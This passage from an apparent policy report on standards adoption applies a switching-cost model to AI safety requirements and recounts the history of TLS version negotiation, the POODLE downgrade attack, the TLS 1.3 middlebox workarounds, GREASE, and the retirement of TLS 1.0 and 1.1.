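Now suppose the new version makes agents screen payment orders for signs of stolen money. This benefits theft victims but not the companies exchanging the orders, so *a* is 1 for both versions. Even if every company switches, each gets 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with 3 before. The change may still benefit society. If each company's switch saves theft victims 0.6, the total gain per company is 0.1, as in the earlier example. But each company would be 0.5 worse off, so if they met to choose a date, they would agree not to switch.

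Backward compatibility doesn't help either, because a company that switched alone would still get a payoff of 2.5 instead of 3. Something, such as a fine, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a large customer, has to make the old version less attractive. The table shows the payoffs and the penalty needed to make the next company switch.

| Share already moved | Stay on old version | Switch, if users benefit | Switch, if only outsiders benefit | Penalty must exceed (if only outsiders benefit) |
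|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | No penalty needed |

The penalty has to be largest at the start, when the first company to move would lose nearly all its partners. Once more than 62.5% of companies have moved, the rest follow without a penalty because the old version has too few users left. If a government's suppliers made up most of the market, it could therefore move the other companies without fining them by requiring the new version from its suppliers.

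Coordination can also make a penalty more effective, although it isn't enough by itself. With a penalty of 0.6, companies get 2.4 each if they all stay and 2.5 each if they all move, so they would now want to agree on a date. Without an agreement, a company that moved alone would get only 0.5. A regulator that set a common deadline and a penalty just above 0.5 could achieve what would otherwise take a penalty above 2.5.

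Many AI safety rules do not affect whether systems can work together. If each company can screen for stolen money privately, before its agent sends an order in the usual format, it keeps all its partners and loses only the 0.5 that screening costs. Any penalty above 0.5 is enough to make companies screen from the first day. But the last company to start screening needs as large a penalty as the first, because working without screening stays just as useful however many others switch.

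Shared formats for identifying agents, passing on permissions or recording approvals are the AI requirements most like the case where users benefit, provided they save the users money or trouble. Requirements to test models for dangerous abilities, or to stop customers from using agents to attack strangers, are closer to the case where only outsiders benefit. The 30-day rule for restoring deleted files lies in between, because the developer pays and its customers benefit. Buyers might reward the developer if they could easily tell which products had the feature.

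Rivalry between developers complicates this division. A developer that adds a slow safety check may lose customers to a faster product, but it loses fewer if its rivals add the check at the same time. An industry agreement can therefore help even when outsiders receive the benefit. Each developer would still save money by quietly skipping the check, so somebody would have to inspect them.

### What internet engineers learned about adoption

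The Internet Architecture Board reached similar conclusions from experience. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared successful and unsuccessful protocols and concluded that early success depended most on meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit before everyone else joined. Ideally, the benefits should exceed the costs at every organisation that has to change, including the costs of software, new hardware, retraining and changes to billing. Thaler and Aboba chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how often each condition matters.

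Security had little effect on a protocol's early success. Attackers often ignored a protocol until it was common enough to be worth attacking, and by then it had a large installed base. Thaler and Aboba thought a popular protocol could survive such attacks if its designers had left room to fix the flaws. One of their examples was WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi. An AI agent protocol could spread in the same way, with weak safety requirements that cause little trouble until many companies depend on it.

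*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017) deals more directly with replacing old versions. Thaler observed that if a change brings benefits only after many others have made it, the natural incentive is to delay. The move from IPv4 to IPv6 was still under way 21 years after IPv6 was published. Websites and internet providers gained almost nothing by adopting IPv6 before others did, since everyone they wanted to reach already had IPv4. Engineers also found ways to make IPv4's limited supply of addresses last longer, which solved immediate problems but further weakened the case for moving.

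Government efforts to promote IPv6 had disappointing results. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6. Thaler judged that few of these measures were valuable enough to cause much adoption. One possible reason is that, as in the model, a modest penalty or subsidy does little while most of a company's partners still use the old version.

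Coordinated events worked better. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies turned on IPv6 together, so that none would be the only one to lose customers if something broke. They planned to turn it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on. The organisers of a later event, World IPv6 Launch, asked websites to enable IPv6 permanently and large internet providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users. Thaler credited the Internet Society, a nonprofit, with bringing the competitors together. But adoption began to rise significantly only after some regions ran out of IPv4 addresses, so the events were not the only cause.

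Engineers got past another standstill by making the early steps easy. Explicit Congestion Notification lets routers warn computers that a network is becoming congested before data gets lost. After it was standardised in 2001, some home routers crashed when they received the new signals, and firewalls began to block them. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started to accept the feature if another computer asked for it, without asking for it themselves, which carried little risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. For the feature to be used, other computers still had to request it and routers had to send the warnings, but server support removed one reason to wait.

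Thaler warned that when two versions run side by side, the old one may keep gaining users during a long overlap, and attackers can choose whichever is weaker. Switching everyone on a single day avoids both problems, but he considered this impractical for the whole internet. He advised planners to find out what people have deployed, explain what each party gains, set conditions for moving from one phase to the next, measure progress and prepare a way to reverse the change. He also cautioned them against wishful thinking about other people's incentives.

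### What holds AI deployments in place

AI deployments have several sources of inertia, and a remedy for one may not address another. Direct evidence about them is scarce, so the argument for most of them relies on how companies buy and use these systems.

Integrations are the kind of existing deployment most familiar from internet protocols. A company connects an agent to its calendar, customer records and payment system, and each connection accepts messages only in a certain form. If a new version of the standard requires a signed approval with every payment, the agent and the payment system both have to change. Backward compatibility can help, because the payment system can start accepting signed approvals before it requires them. Settings that users write themselves, such as the saved permission rules in Claude Code, are harder to deal with, because the developer cannot tell from a rule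 alone whether anyone's work depends on it.

Certificates slow the adoption of a new version of a standard, even for products that never exchange messages. A supplier that has paid for an audit against the old version has to pay for another against the new one. If it moves early, there may be few auditors qualified to check its product, and its customers may still ask for the old certificate. This is a form of the early-mover disadvantage that Farrell and Saloner described. Certificates that expire give the standards body a regular opportunity to tighten a requirement, as long as suppliers can't keep renewing against the old version.

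Contracts can hold back a company that wants to change. A customer may have agreed to a fixed price, a particular edition of a standard or a product that works in a specified way. Suppose every customer has a three-year contract and renewals are spread evenly over time. Even if every customer accepted the new version on renewal, adoption would take about 17 months to reach the 47.5% at which switching becomes worthwhile in the model. Customers with early renewal dates would bear the cost of incompatibility until then if they switched, so many would probably renew on the old terms. A clause allowing safety requirements to change during the contract would shorten the wait, but the supplier would want a higher price for accepting it.

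An outside deadline can override certificates and contracts if companies believe they will have to meet it. They have reason to doubt this if they have seen other deadlines postponed, as the payment card industry's deadline for abandoning early TLS was, or if they expect the law to exempt systems already in use.

Employees who use an agent are the closest parallel to the QWERTY typists. They learn which prompts to approve and which warnings to ignore, and their managers write procedures around those habits. A developer can change the agent overnight, but it can't retrain its customers' staff, so it has an incentive to fit the new safety feature into the old routine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) describes an example from aviation. When Boeing updated the 737, it modified the existing aircraft partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator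 training. The modified aircraft handled differently, and Boeing compensated with software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers also form habits of this kind. Each generation of models deployed without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for, even though the next generation is more capable. They compare this to the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had documented seal damage on earlier flights, but NASA took each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues selected famous disasters and acknowledge that such cases do not show how often this kind of drift ends in failure. If they are right, a standard can become harder to raise even when nobody has spent much on complying with it, because years without an accident make it look sufficient.

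Downloadable weights are the hardest source of inertia to remove. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every customer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer can release a safer model under a stricter standard, but the old one will still run, and its users have no certificate or contract to renew.

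Someone who uses such a copy privately doesn't need to be compatible with anyone else. In the model, that person's payoff from the old version stays the same even after 99% of users have moved, and a regulator cannot easily penalize a user it cannot find. A later requirement can affect the copy only when the copy connects to something somebody else controls. For example, a bank can refuse its payment orders if they lack a signed approval, and a cloud company can refuse to host it. Neither can stop it from running on its owner's computer, so a requirement meant to prevent harm there has to be strict enough before the developer releases the weights.

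## How version negotiation failed in TLS

At the start of every connection, two programs that run TLS agree which version of the protocol to use, a step called version negotiation. The rule for this was short and clear, but enough products broke it to complicate the introduction of both TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3. Browser makers worked around those products in a way that also exposed much of the web to an attack in 2014.

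### Choosing the highest shared version

Up to version 1.2, TLS used a method called "highest mutually supported version". The client (the program that opens the connection, usually a browser on the web) sent the number of the newest version it supported. The server replied with the newest version that both supported.

Each version number takes up two bytes. The numbers continue those of SSL, so they don't match the names:

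| Version | Bytes |
|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | (3,0) |
| TLS 1.0 | (3,1) |
| TLS 1.1 | (3,2) |
| TLS 1.2 | (3,3) |
| TLS 1.3, as first planned | (3,4) |

*Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Sullivan's account from the internet company Cloudflare, gives the example of a browser that supports TLS 1.2 and sends (3,3) to a server that supports only TLS 1.0. The server replies (3,1), and the connection continues with TLS 1.0 if the browser accepts that version and ends if it does not. The same rule covers versions that do not exist yet, so a TLS 1.2 server that receives (3,8) should reply (3,3) and continue.

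Some servers failed when they received a TLS version number higher than any they supported, a fault engineers call version intolerance. The blog post *TLS version intolerance* describes servers that returned an error, closed the connection or left the browser waiting for a reply that never came.

The fault can stay hidden for years. If a programmer in 2003, when TLS 1.0 was the newest version, wrote a server that mistakenly rejected version numbers above (3,1), the mistake would not show up in ordinary connections until browsers began to send (3,2) or (3,3). A tester who thought to try a nonexistent version, such as (3,8), could have found it in a minute.

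### Retries and the POODLE attack

When browsers began to offer TLS 1.2, some TLS 1.0 servers disconnected instead of replying with version (3,1). Sullivan describes three choices for browser makers: turn on TLS 1.2 and lose those websites, wait for the owners to repair their servers, or retry with a lower version whenever a connection failed. Users expect websites to keep working after a browser update. Qualys' *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* points out that they blame the browser when a site fails, even if the server is at fault. Waiting had not solved the problem, so most browsers retried with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0 and finally SSL 3.0.

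Retrying with older versions got around the faulty servers, but a browser could not tell a faulty server from an attacker interfering with the network. Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2. An attacker between them blocks the browser's first message, so the browser tries again with TLS 1.1. The attacker blocks that attempt and the next one, with TLS 1.0, then lets the SSL 3.0 attempt through. The browser and server now use SSL 3.0, which is older and much weaker than TLS 1.2. Engineers call this a downgrade.

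For some years this seemed a minor risk, because nobody had published a severe flaw in SSL 3.0. In October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that lets someone on the network path uncover encrypted information with little effort. Very few web connections used SSL 3.0 by then, but most browsers and servers still supported it as a last resort, and an attacker could use the retries to force their connections down to it.

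A safety requirement could fail in the same way. Suppose a new format for payment orders includes a signed approval, but the bank still accepts the old format, which doesn't. If agents resend an order in the old format whenever the new one fails, anyone who can make the new format fail can bypass the approval.

Browsers responded to POODLE by dropping SSL 3.0, which broke only the few sites that offered nothing newer. Servers were slower to drop it. According to Sullivan, over 10% of the sites in Qualys's regular survey still supported SSL 3.0 in late 2017.

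Möller and Adam Langley had also proposed a warning signal, called a Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV), a few months before POODLE. A browser that is retrying a connection adds the SCSV, a code that does not stand for any cipher, to its list of cipher suites. If the server recognises the code and supports a higher version than the browser is now offering, it closes the connection, because the two should have agreed on the higher version. Older servers ignore the code, as they should ignore any cipher suite they do not know. An attacker can still break a connection but can no longer weaken it. This works only if both sides have added the feature, and a browser cannot know in advance whether the server has.

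The more complete solution was to stop retrying. Each failed attempt had slowed page loading, and Sullivan reports that after several years of poor performance most of the affected websites repaired their servers. Firefox stopped retrying in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

### The version number that TLS 1.3 could not use

The designers of TLS 1.3 planned to give it the version number (3,4), and had written 15 drafts using that number by mid-2016. They assumed that server owners had learned from POODLE to negotiate correctly. But when Qualys surveyed about 150,000 popular websites in July 2016, 3.2% rejected an offer of TLS 1.3. *Thoughts on Version Intolerance* (Kario, 2016) reported partial results from a separate scan, in which 469 of 12,606 servers (3.7%) rejected it.

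Kario's other results suggest that the makers of the failing servers had learned to handle one new version number, but not new numbers in general. About 800 of the servers did not support TLS 1.2, but only one server in the whole scan rejected an offer of it. Nearly all of those 800 therefore negotiated correctly when they received (3,3), which browsers had been sending for years. Hundreds of servers failed on (3,4), which hardly anyone had sent, and 556 failed on the number after that.

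The problem had once been much larger. At the peak, Qualys found that about 12% of servers rejected TLS 1.3 and over 60% rejected an imaginary "TLS 2". Most of these failures occurred because servers rejected a new value in a second version number, carried in the outer wrapping of TLS messages. The second number was unnecessary, so the designers deprecated it, and the draft at the time fixed it at the value for TLS 1.0. When Qualys changed its test to match in May 2015, the failure rate dropped sharply, even though the servers still had the same fault.

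A failure rate of 3% still meant thousands of websites, and browser makers did not want to bring back the retries. David Benjamin of Google proposed that browsers leave (3,3) in the old version field and list the versions they support in an extension, an optional block of data with a numbered label. Servers should skip any extension whose label they do not recognise. The designers adopted the proposal in draft 16, in September 2016.

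A browser that supports TLS 1.3 and 1.2 now sends (3,3) in the old field and lists both (3,4) and (3,3) in the extension. A TLS 1.2 server ignores the extension, reads the old field and chooses TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 server ignores the old field and picks a version from the list, skipping any it does not recognize. Unlike a single number, the list also lets a client leave out a version it no longer accepts.

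Most servers tolerated the change. Kario had warned that a longer opening message might expose other bugs, since 15.5% of the servers had rejected a deliberately crowded one of about 2,800 bytes. That test was more extreme than ordinary use, but it showed that servers mishandled more than version numbers.

Hanno Böck, a journalist and security researcher who had also measured the problem, noted another drawback in the slides *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, which was that TLS would now have three version numbers, two of them useless. Böck had also contacted companies with faulty products or websites. Cisco replied that it could do nothing about devices past their last day of support. PayPal considered the issue outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, and Apple and eBay did not reply. Given these responses, the designers could not count on the remaining 3% to disappear on its own.

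### Middleboxes and the disguise

In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users. Many more connections failed than the browser makers expected, and some users could not use TLS 1.3 with any website. Engineers traced the failures to middleboxes, devices that sit between two communicating systems and inspect, filter or alter their traffic. Employers use them to scan staff traffic, and internet providers use them to block banned websites.

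Some middleboxes read only the unencrypted start of a connection, and they treated as essential several fields that had been there since SSL 3.0 but that TLS 1.3 removed. Other middleboxes decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, so they act as the server towards the browser and as the browser towards the server. Such a device should write its own opening message and offer only what it supports. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) describes a Cisco product, Firepower, that in one mode copied unknown extensions from the browser's message instead. It therefore passed on the browser's offer of TLS 1.3, which it did not support.

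*Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) compared the additional failures that three companies had measured with TLS 1.3, which were minimal at Facebook, about 1.5% in Firefox and about 3.4% in Chrome. Eric Rescorla, the editor of the TLS 1.3 specification, saw two options. Browsers could go back to retrying with TLS 1.2, or the designers could make small changes so that TLS 1.3 got through more middleboxes. Retrying would have let an attacker force a downgrade, as it had before POODLE.

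The designers chose to make TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, following an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. In draft 22, published in November 2017, the server's reply also has the TLS 1.2 number, (3,3), in its version field, with the real version in an extension. The draft restored fields for a session ID and compression. It also allowed both sides to send a dummy ChangeCipherSpec, an old message that used to announce the switch to encryption. The receiver now ignores it. To a middlebox, the result resembles two programs resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session.

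*IETF 100* (Salz, 2017), the minutes of that month's meeting in Singapore, records strong consensus both for the changes and against requiring everyone to use compatibility mode, the optional part of the disguise.

Browser makers tested the disguise before the IETF finished the standard. The table gives the share of connections or browsers that succeeded in each test.

| Test | Server | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 without the disguise | TLS 1.3 with the disguise |
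|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, draft 18 | Cloudflare | 97.8% | 96.1% | Not tested |
| Chrome, draft 18 | Gmail | 98.3% | 92.3% | Not tested |
| Chrome, later test | Not stated | 98.6% | Not reported | 98.8% |
| Firefox Beta, November–December 2017 | Gmail | 98.42% | 97.09% | 98.37% |
| Firefox Nightly, December 2017 | Facebook | 95.15% | 94.98% (partly disguised) | 95.19% |

*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes the best documented of these tests, which ran in Firefox Beta. About 160,800 browsers completed it. Each one tried to fetch a small file from Gmail with TLS 1.2, with draft 18 of TLS 1.3 and with a disguised version of draft 18. It tried each variant five times, in shuffled order, and counted the variant as working if any attempt succeeded. TLS 1.2 failed for 1.58% of browsers, draft 18 for 2.91% and the disguised version for 1.63%.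 The disguised version's failure rate was close enough to that of TLS 1.2 for chance to explain the difference, but draft 18's was far too high.

### Why the failure rates differ

The success rate for TLS 1.2 ranges from 95% to almost 99% across the tests, partly because some countries block the websites used as targets. Rescorla limited the Beta test to browsers set to US English because Gmail was often blocked elsewhere. *More compatibility measurement results* (Rescorla, 2017) reported the Nightly test later that month. That test still included many users in China and Vietnam, and without them the failure rate for TLS 1.2 fell from 4.85% to 3.25%. Blocking affects both versions in a test, so the useful comparison is between versions in the same test.

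Without the disguise, TLS 1.3's failure rate was higher than TLS 1.2's by 6 percentage points in Chrome's early test, 1.7 in Firefox's early test and 1.3 in the Beta test. Some companies measured ordinary browsing, while others made each browser run every variant. They also had different mixes of mobile, desktop and office users, who do not all encounter the same middleboxes. The Beta test counted one success in five attempts as a success, so it mainly measured connections that never worked. Rescorla did not estimate how much each of these differences affected the results.

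The Nightly test found almost no gap, partly because it used draft 22, which included some of the disguise even when compatibility mode was off. None of its differences was statistically significant. Together, the tests support the conclusion that disguised TLS 1.3 worked about as well as TLS 1.2, but they do not establish a single failure rate for the whole internet.

Even large tests missed some problems. When Chrome 63 turned on draft 22 of TLS 1.3 for 95% of its updated users in December 2017, the web pages that control some Canon printers stopped working. The printers used a software library called BSAFE, which had given the number 40 to an experimental extension. TLS 1.3 used the same number for its key share, the data from which the two sides compute their encryption keys. Researchers had earlier found no evidence that BSAFE had ever shipped with this extension. Canon planned an update,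 but people seldom update their printers, so the designers changed the number in the next draft.

### What the IETF kept and gave up

The compatibility changes did not weaken the encryption. TLS 1.3 still removed the old ciphers and encrypted more of the handshake, and browsers could deploy it without going back to insecure retries. The designers gave up much of the cleaner message format they had wanted:

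| Part of the handshake | Earlier design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Version field in the client's message | (3,4) | Always (3,3), with the real versions in an extension |
| Version field in the server's reply | (3,4) | Always (3,3), with the real version in an extension |
| Session ID and compression fields in the server's reply | Removed | Restored |
| ChangeCipherSpec | Removed | Optional dummy message |
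| Number of the key share extension | 40 | 51 |

TLS can never again use the old version field to announce a new version. Rescorla's revised specification of 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, even requires servers to reject a TLS 1.3 opening message with any number but the required one in that field. The IETF has made the field's value constant, as servers had wrongly assumed it was.

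The specification also advises against retrying with lower versions and adds a warning that clients can check. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to use TLS 1.2, it ends a random number in its reply with a fixed marker, whose first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD". The marker shows a TLS 1.3 client that both sides could have used TLS 1.3, so the client closes the connection. An attacker cannot normally remove the marker unnoticed, because the server signs the random number. The protection fails if the connection uses static RSA, an older key exchange method that has no such signature.

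The work also took time. Cloudflare turned on TLS 1.3 for its customers' websites in September 2016, but more than a year later no major browser had it on by default. The IETF published the final standard in August 2018.

Böck objected to the whole approach and, in *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?*, asked for the names of the companies whose middleboxes caused the failures. Böck hoped that large firms such as Google would threaten to boycott those companies. Google had declined to name products, but it changed its policy in December 2017, when it had nearly run out of changes to the message format that might help. Sullivan thought it unfair to blame only the manufacturers, because programmers build for the traffic they see and TLS had looked much the same for twenty years.

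There are reasonable arguments both for and against accommodating faulty middleboxes. A person whose employer runs one usually cannot replace it, so refusing to accommodate the device would have punished the wrong party. But once TLS 1.3 worked through faulty middleboxes, their makers had less reason to repair them, and the next change to TLS may fail on the same devices. A standards body could accommodate faulty products while publishing their names and the date when the accommodation will end.

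Adoption of TLS 1.3 was fast once the standard was ready. Holz, Hiller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web*, found it in about 20% of the connections they observed 15 months after its publication, whereas TLS 1.2 had taken more than five years to be adopted. They attributed the speed to a few very large companies. Google and Facebook controlled software at both ends of many connections, so they could try a change, measure the failures and revise it. A group that writes AI safety standards may not have members who are able to run such tests or willing to share the results.

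### Does lack of use explain the failures?

Thomson and Pauly argue that a protocol's mechanisms for change remain reliable only if people keep using them. Langley compared an unused mechanism to a door hinge that rusts shut. Kario's results fit this explanation well, because servers handled the version number they received every day and failed on the next one.

Server Name Indication, a TLS extension, is a useful comparison. Browsers use it to name the site they want, because many websites can share one server. The designers allowed for several types of name, but the IETF standardised only one, the domain name. Software now handles other types so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding any. The same technique works in other TLS extensions, which suggests that the design was not the problem.

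Email shows that an extension mechanism in constant use can last. A mail program must read a message's header fields to deliver it, and it regularly encounters fields it does not recognize. Users would soon notice if it mishandled those fields. Thomson and Pauly add that protocols with this kind of header have succeeded despite design flaws, so frequent use may matter more than good design.

The Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which administrators use to monitor network equipment, is harder to fit into the theory. Its first version required devices to discard any message with a different version number and do nothing else. This rule had no practical use until a second version existed, yet older devices followed it correctly when later versions arrived. Thomson and Pauly think this probably worked because the rule was clear and simple.

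The TLS rule was also simple, but it required more of a server, which had to choose a lower version and continue the handshake. An SNMP device only had to ignore a message, which made the SNMP rule easier to implement but did not help the two sides find a shared version. Clear rules can evidently survive without use if they require very little. Thomson and Pauly also acknowledge that the amount of use a mechanism needs varies between protocols.

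### Greasing and its limits

If a mechanism fails because nobody uses it, engineers can use it artificially. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves values for this purpose that the IETF will never give a meaning. Greasing means regularly sending these values so that other systems keep tolerating unknown ones. TLS has 16 of them for versions and extensions, from 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A up to 0xFAFA.

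A browser might list its versions as 0x5A5A, TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. A correct server ignores the first entry, which is meaningless, and chooses TLS 1.3. A faulty server disconnects, so its developer is likely to discover the fault the first time somebody tests the server with that browser, before any customer has installed it, rather than years later. If a server selects the meaningless value, the browser must end the connection.

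Programmers can defeat greasing by accident. If browsers always sent the same meaningless value, a programmer might write code to ignore only that value, so Benjamin recommends choosing values at random. But if a browser changes its message on every connection, it may fail once and succeed when it automatically tries again, which hides the fault. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping some choices constant for a period, such as one release of the browser. A browser also should not retry without the meaningless values after a failure, since faulty servers would then appear to work.

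Greasing could not have worked in the original version field, because the field held only one number and a meaningless value would have replaced the client's true version. Moving the versions into an extension got around the faulty servers. Because the extension holds a list, browsers could also include a meaningless value alongside their real versions to test whether servers would accept future versions.

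Greasing might not have exposed the fault in the Canon printers. Their software could have ignored every reserved value and still failed on extension 40, because it already used that number for something else. Greasing in TLS also mainly tests servers, as Sullivan notes, so middleboxes can still develop their own faults.

Thomson and Pauly call greasing superficial because it checks whether a system ignores an unknown value, not whether it could support a real new feature. They say it has exposed some faults in TLS but has not proved effective more generally. It also depends on enough companies accepting occasional failures and on somebody reporting them. Google found that users reported only a tiny fraction of problems.

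Besides sending unknown values to test whether other systems can tolerate something new, Thomson and Pauly suggest temporarily switching off nonessential parts of a protocol to find out which systems still depend on them. The IETF needed this information about the early versions of TLS before it could withdraw them.

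## Withdrawing TLS 1.0 and 1.1

The IETF published TLS 1.2 in August 2008 but did not forbid TLS 1.0 and 1.1 until March 2021. By then, browser makers and the payment card industry had done much of the work of removing the old versions, after postponing their own deadlines.

### Why a stronger version does not remove a weaker one

When a server's owner adds TLS 1.2, newer browsers use it and older ones keep using TLS 1.0, so the upgrade breaks nothing. Removing TLS 1.0 is a separate decision with a less obvious benefit. The owner might lose a few visitors and, as Housley points out, can never know exactly what software everyone else is running.

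The move from SHA-1 to its stronger successor, SHA-256, shows how delays add up. Housley reports that engineers wrote the specifications and code fairly promptly, but widespread use took more than five years. Many software companies saved SHA-256 for their next release, so customers had to wait for it and install it, and administrators then had to change its settings. Owners of home equipment often couldn't find new firmware, or the manufacturer never made any. Infrastructure providers refused to switch until all their potential clients could use SHA-256.

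Certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity, can take even longer to replace. A certification authority vouches for websites using its own certificate, which people often expect to last for decades. If a browser stops accepting that certificate's signature method, it also has to reject every website certificate that depends on the authority's certificate.

TLS 1.2 had a slow start too. Many people at first thought TLS 1.0 was good enough, according to *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites*, an article by the internet monitoring company Netcraft. Firefox was the last major browser to add TLS 1.2, in 2014. In 2011, researchers had demonstrated BEAST, an attack on a flaw in TLS 1.0 that TLS 1.1 had already fixed. Few browsers supported the newer versions at the time, and Housley notes that many sites responded to the attack by switching from modern ciphers to older,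 clearly weaker ones.

### The payment card deadline

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks founded in 2006, set an early deadline. Companies that handle card payments have to follow its Data Security Standard. In April 2015, six months after the POODLE attack, the council announced that these companies could not rely on SSL or TLS 1.0 for security after 30 June 2016.

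Eight months later the council moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Gray (2015), in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, explained that SSL was still widely used, that the council had kept collecting feedback from the market, and that the new date gave companies more time to migrate. Gray thanked several trade associations for their feedback, including those representing American restaurants and retailers.

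Gray still called the vulnerabilities serious, cited official advice that no patch could adequately repair them, and urged companies not to wait. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) reported that 67% of sites in a November 2015 survey had inadequate security, though this figure was not specific to old versions of TLS. The bulletin did not estimate how many businesses would have missed the 2016 deadline, so it is hard to judge whether they needed two more years.

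The council kept some parts of the original timetable:

- New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or later immediately.
- Payment processors and other service providers had to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016.
- Existing systems had until June 2018. If one failed a security scan because it used SSL, its owner could get an exception by showing a plan to migrate in time.
- Payment terminals could keep using the old versions after 2018 if somebody verified that known attacks did not work on them.

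This order was sensible because a shop cannot move to a newer version until its payment processor accepts that version. The last item is an example of grandfathering, or exempting existing systems from a new requirement. As a condition of the exemption, the council required owners to verify their terminals again whenever someone discovered a new vulnerability in SSL or TLS.

### Four browser makers set a date

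In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018) reported that only 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections still used either version and that TLS 1.0 no longer met the card industry's standard. Mozilla wrote in *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) that it knew of no specific problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action, so the planned withdrawal was not a response to an emergency.

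The old versions looked much more common in surveys of websites than in counts of connections, probably because most connections go to large sites, which had already upgraded. Mozilla cited a Qualys finding that 94% of sites supported TLS 1.2, so 6% did not.

Chrome's developers normally avoid "hopeful deprecations", in which they announce a feature's removal and hope that people stop using it in time. In the discussion of Benjamin's *Intent to Deprecate* (2018), Rick Byers of Google asked why TLS should be an exception, given that Chrome had so far failed to remove several other web features. Adam Langley replied that the TLS version depends on the server's software, and most servers use one of a few TLS programs, so an administrator usually only has to install an update. Other web features are scattered through the code of individual pages, where nobody can replace them automatically. By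 the same reasoning, a safety check in a software library that many AI agents share should be easier to strengthen than permission rules that each user has written.

Daniel Bratell of Opera supported the plan but was less optimistic. A server without TLS 1.2 had probably gone five to ten years without a proper upgrade, so Bratell doubted that its owner would replace it within another year.

Google increased the pressure in steps. Thompson (2020), in *Intent to Remove*, and in later updates to the same discussion, gave the timetable:

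| Chrome version | What happened when Chrome reached a site with only TLS 1.0 or 1.1 |
|---|---|
| 72 (January 2019) | A warning appeared in the tools that web developers use |
| 79 (December 2019) | Chrome labelled the site "Not Secure" |
| 84 (July 2020, planned for version 81) | A full-page warning appeared, which the user could click past |
| 98 (February 2022) | Chrome refused to connect |

The share of Chrome page loads that used TLS 1.0 or 1.1 fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later. Most of that drop came before ordinary users saw any warning. The announcement probably contributed, but some owners would have replaced their servers that year anyway.

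In March 2020, Netcraft counted more than 850,000 websites that did not support anything newer than TLS 1.1. All but about 9,000 supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0. They included major banks, telecoms companies and government sites such as California's tax service centre. Some owners may never have seen a warning. The British mobile network O2, for example, used an old server only to redirect visitors to another address, so visitors had moved on before their browsers could display a warning. Mozilla's engineers expected the change to affect "thousands of sites", far fewer than Netcraft counted, but Netcraft's total may include many sites that hardly anyone visited.

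### Firefox changes course

Firefox 74 dropped both versions in March 2020, as planned. Mozilla's *Security means more with Firefox 74* (2020) describes a temporary button on the error page that would let users turn the old versions back on. Soon afterwards, Mozilla restored them for everyone. SecurityWeek's *Browser Makers Delay Removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Support* quotes Mozilla's reason, which was to help people reach "critical government sites sharing COVID19 information". Google and Microsoft also postponed their removals.

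Softpedia's *Mozilla Firefox Re-Enables TLS 1.0 and 1.1 amid the Coronavirus Outbreak* reported that Mozilla planned to turn the protocols back on remotely in copies of Firefox 74 that people had already installed, so it didn't need to release a new version. Thaler had advised planners to prepare a way to reverse a transition. That preparation was useful here because a weakly encrypted page was better than an error message for someone looking for public health advice.

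The delay lasted less than four months. Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes* reported that the version released at the end of June no longer supported TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Companies with old internal systems could keep using the protocols in Chrome for longer, through a setting that Google planned to remove in January 2021 but kept until May.

### The IETF's ban came last

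In 2015, the IETF advised that software SHOULD NOT negotiate TLS 1.0 or 1.1. In March 2021, Moriarty and Farrell changed this to MUST NOT in RFC 8996, without exempting systems already in use.

The IETF also had to update more than 80 other RFCs that relied on the old versions. Some of these set TLS 1.0 or 1.1 as the minimum, and some recommended TLS 1.0 because it would work with the largest number of systems. A developer who followed one of these documents could have ended up with a version that the IETF considered unsafe. The installed base of TLS 1.0 thus included other standards as well as old servers.

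The main browsers had already dropped the old versions, so the IETF was largely confirming a change others had made. Moriarty and Farrell wanted only to give developers another argument for removing old code. An engineer whose manager wants to keep TLS 1.0 for one large customer can now cite the IETF's rule that it MUST NOT be used.

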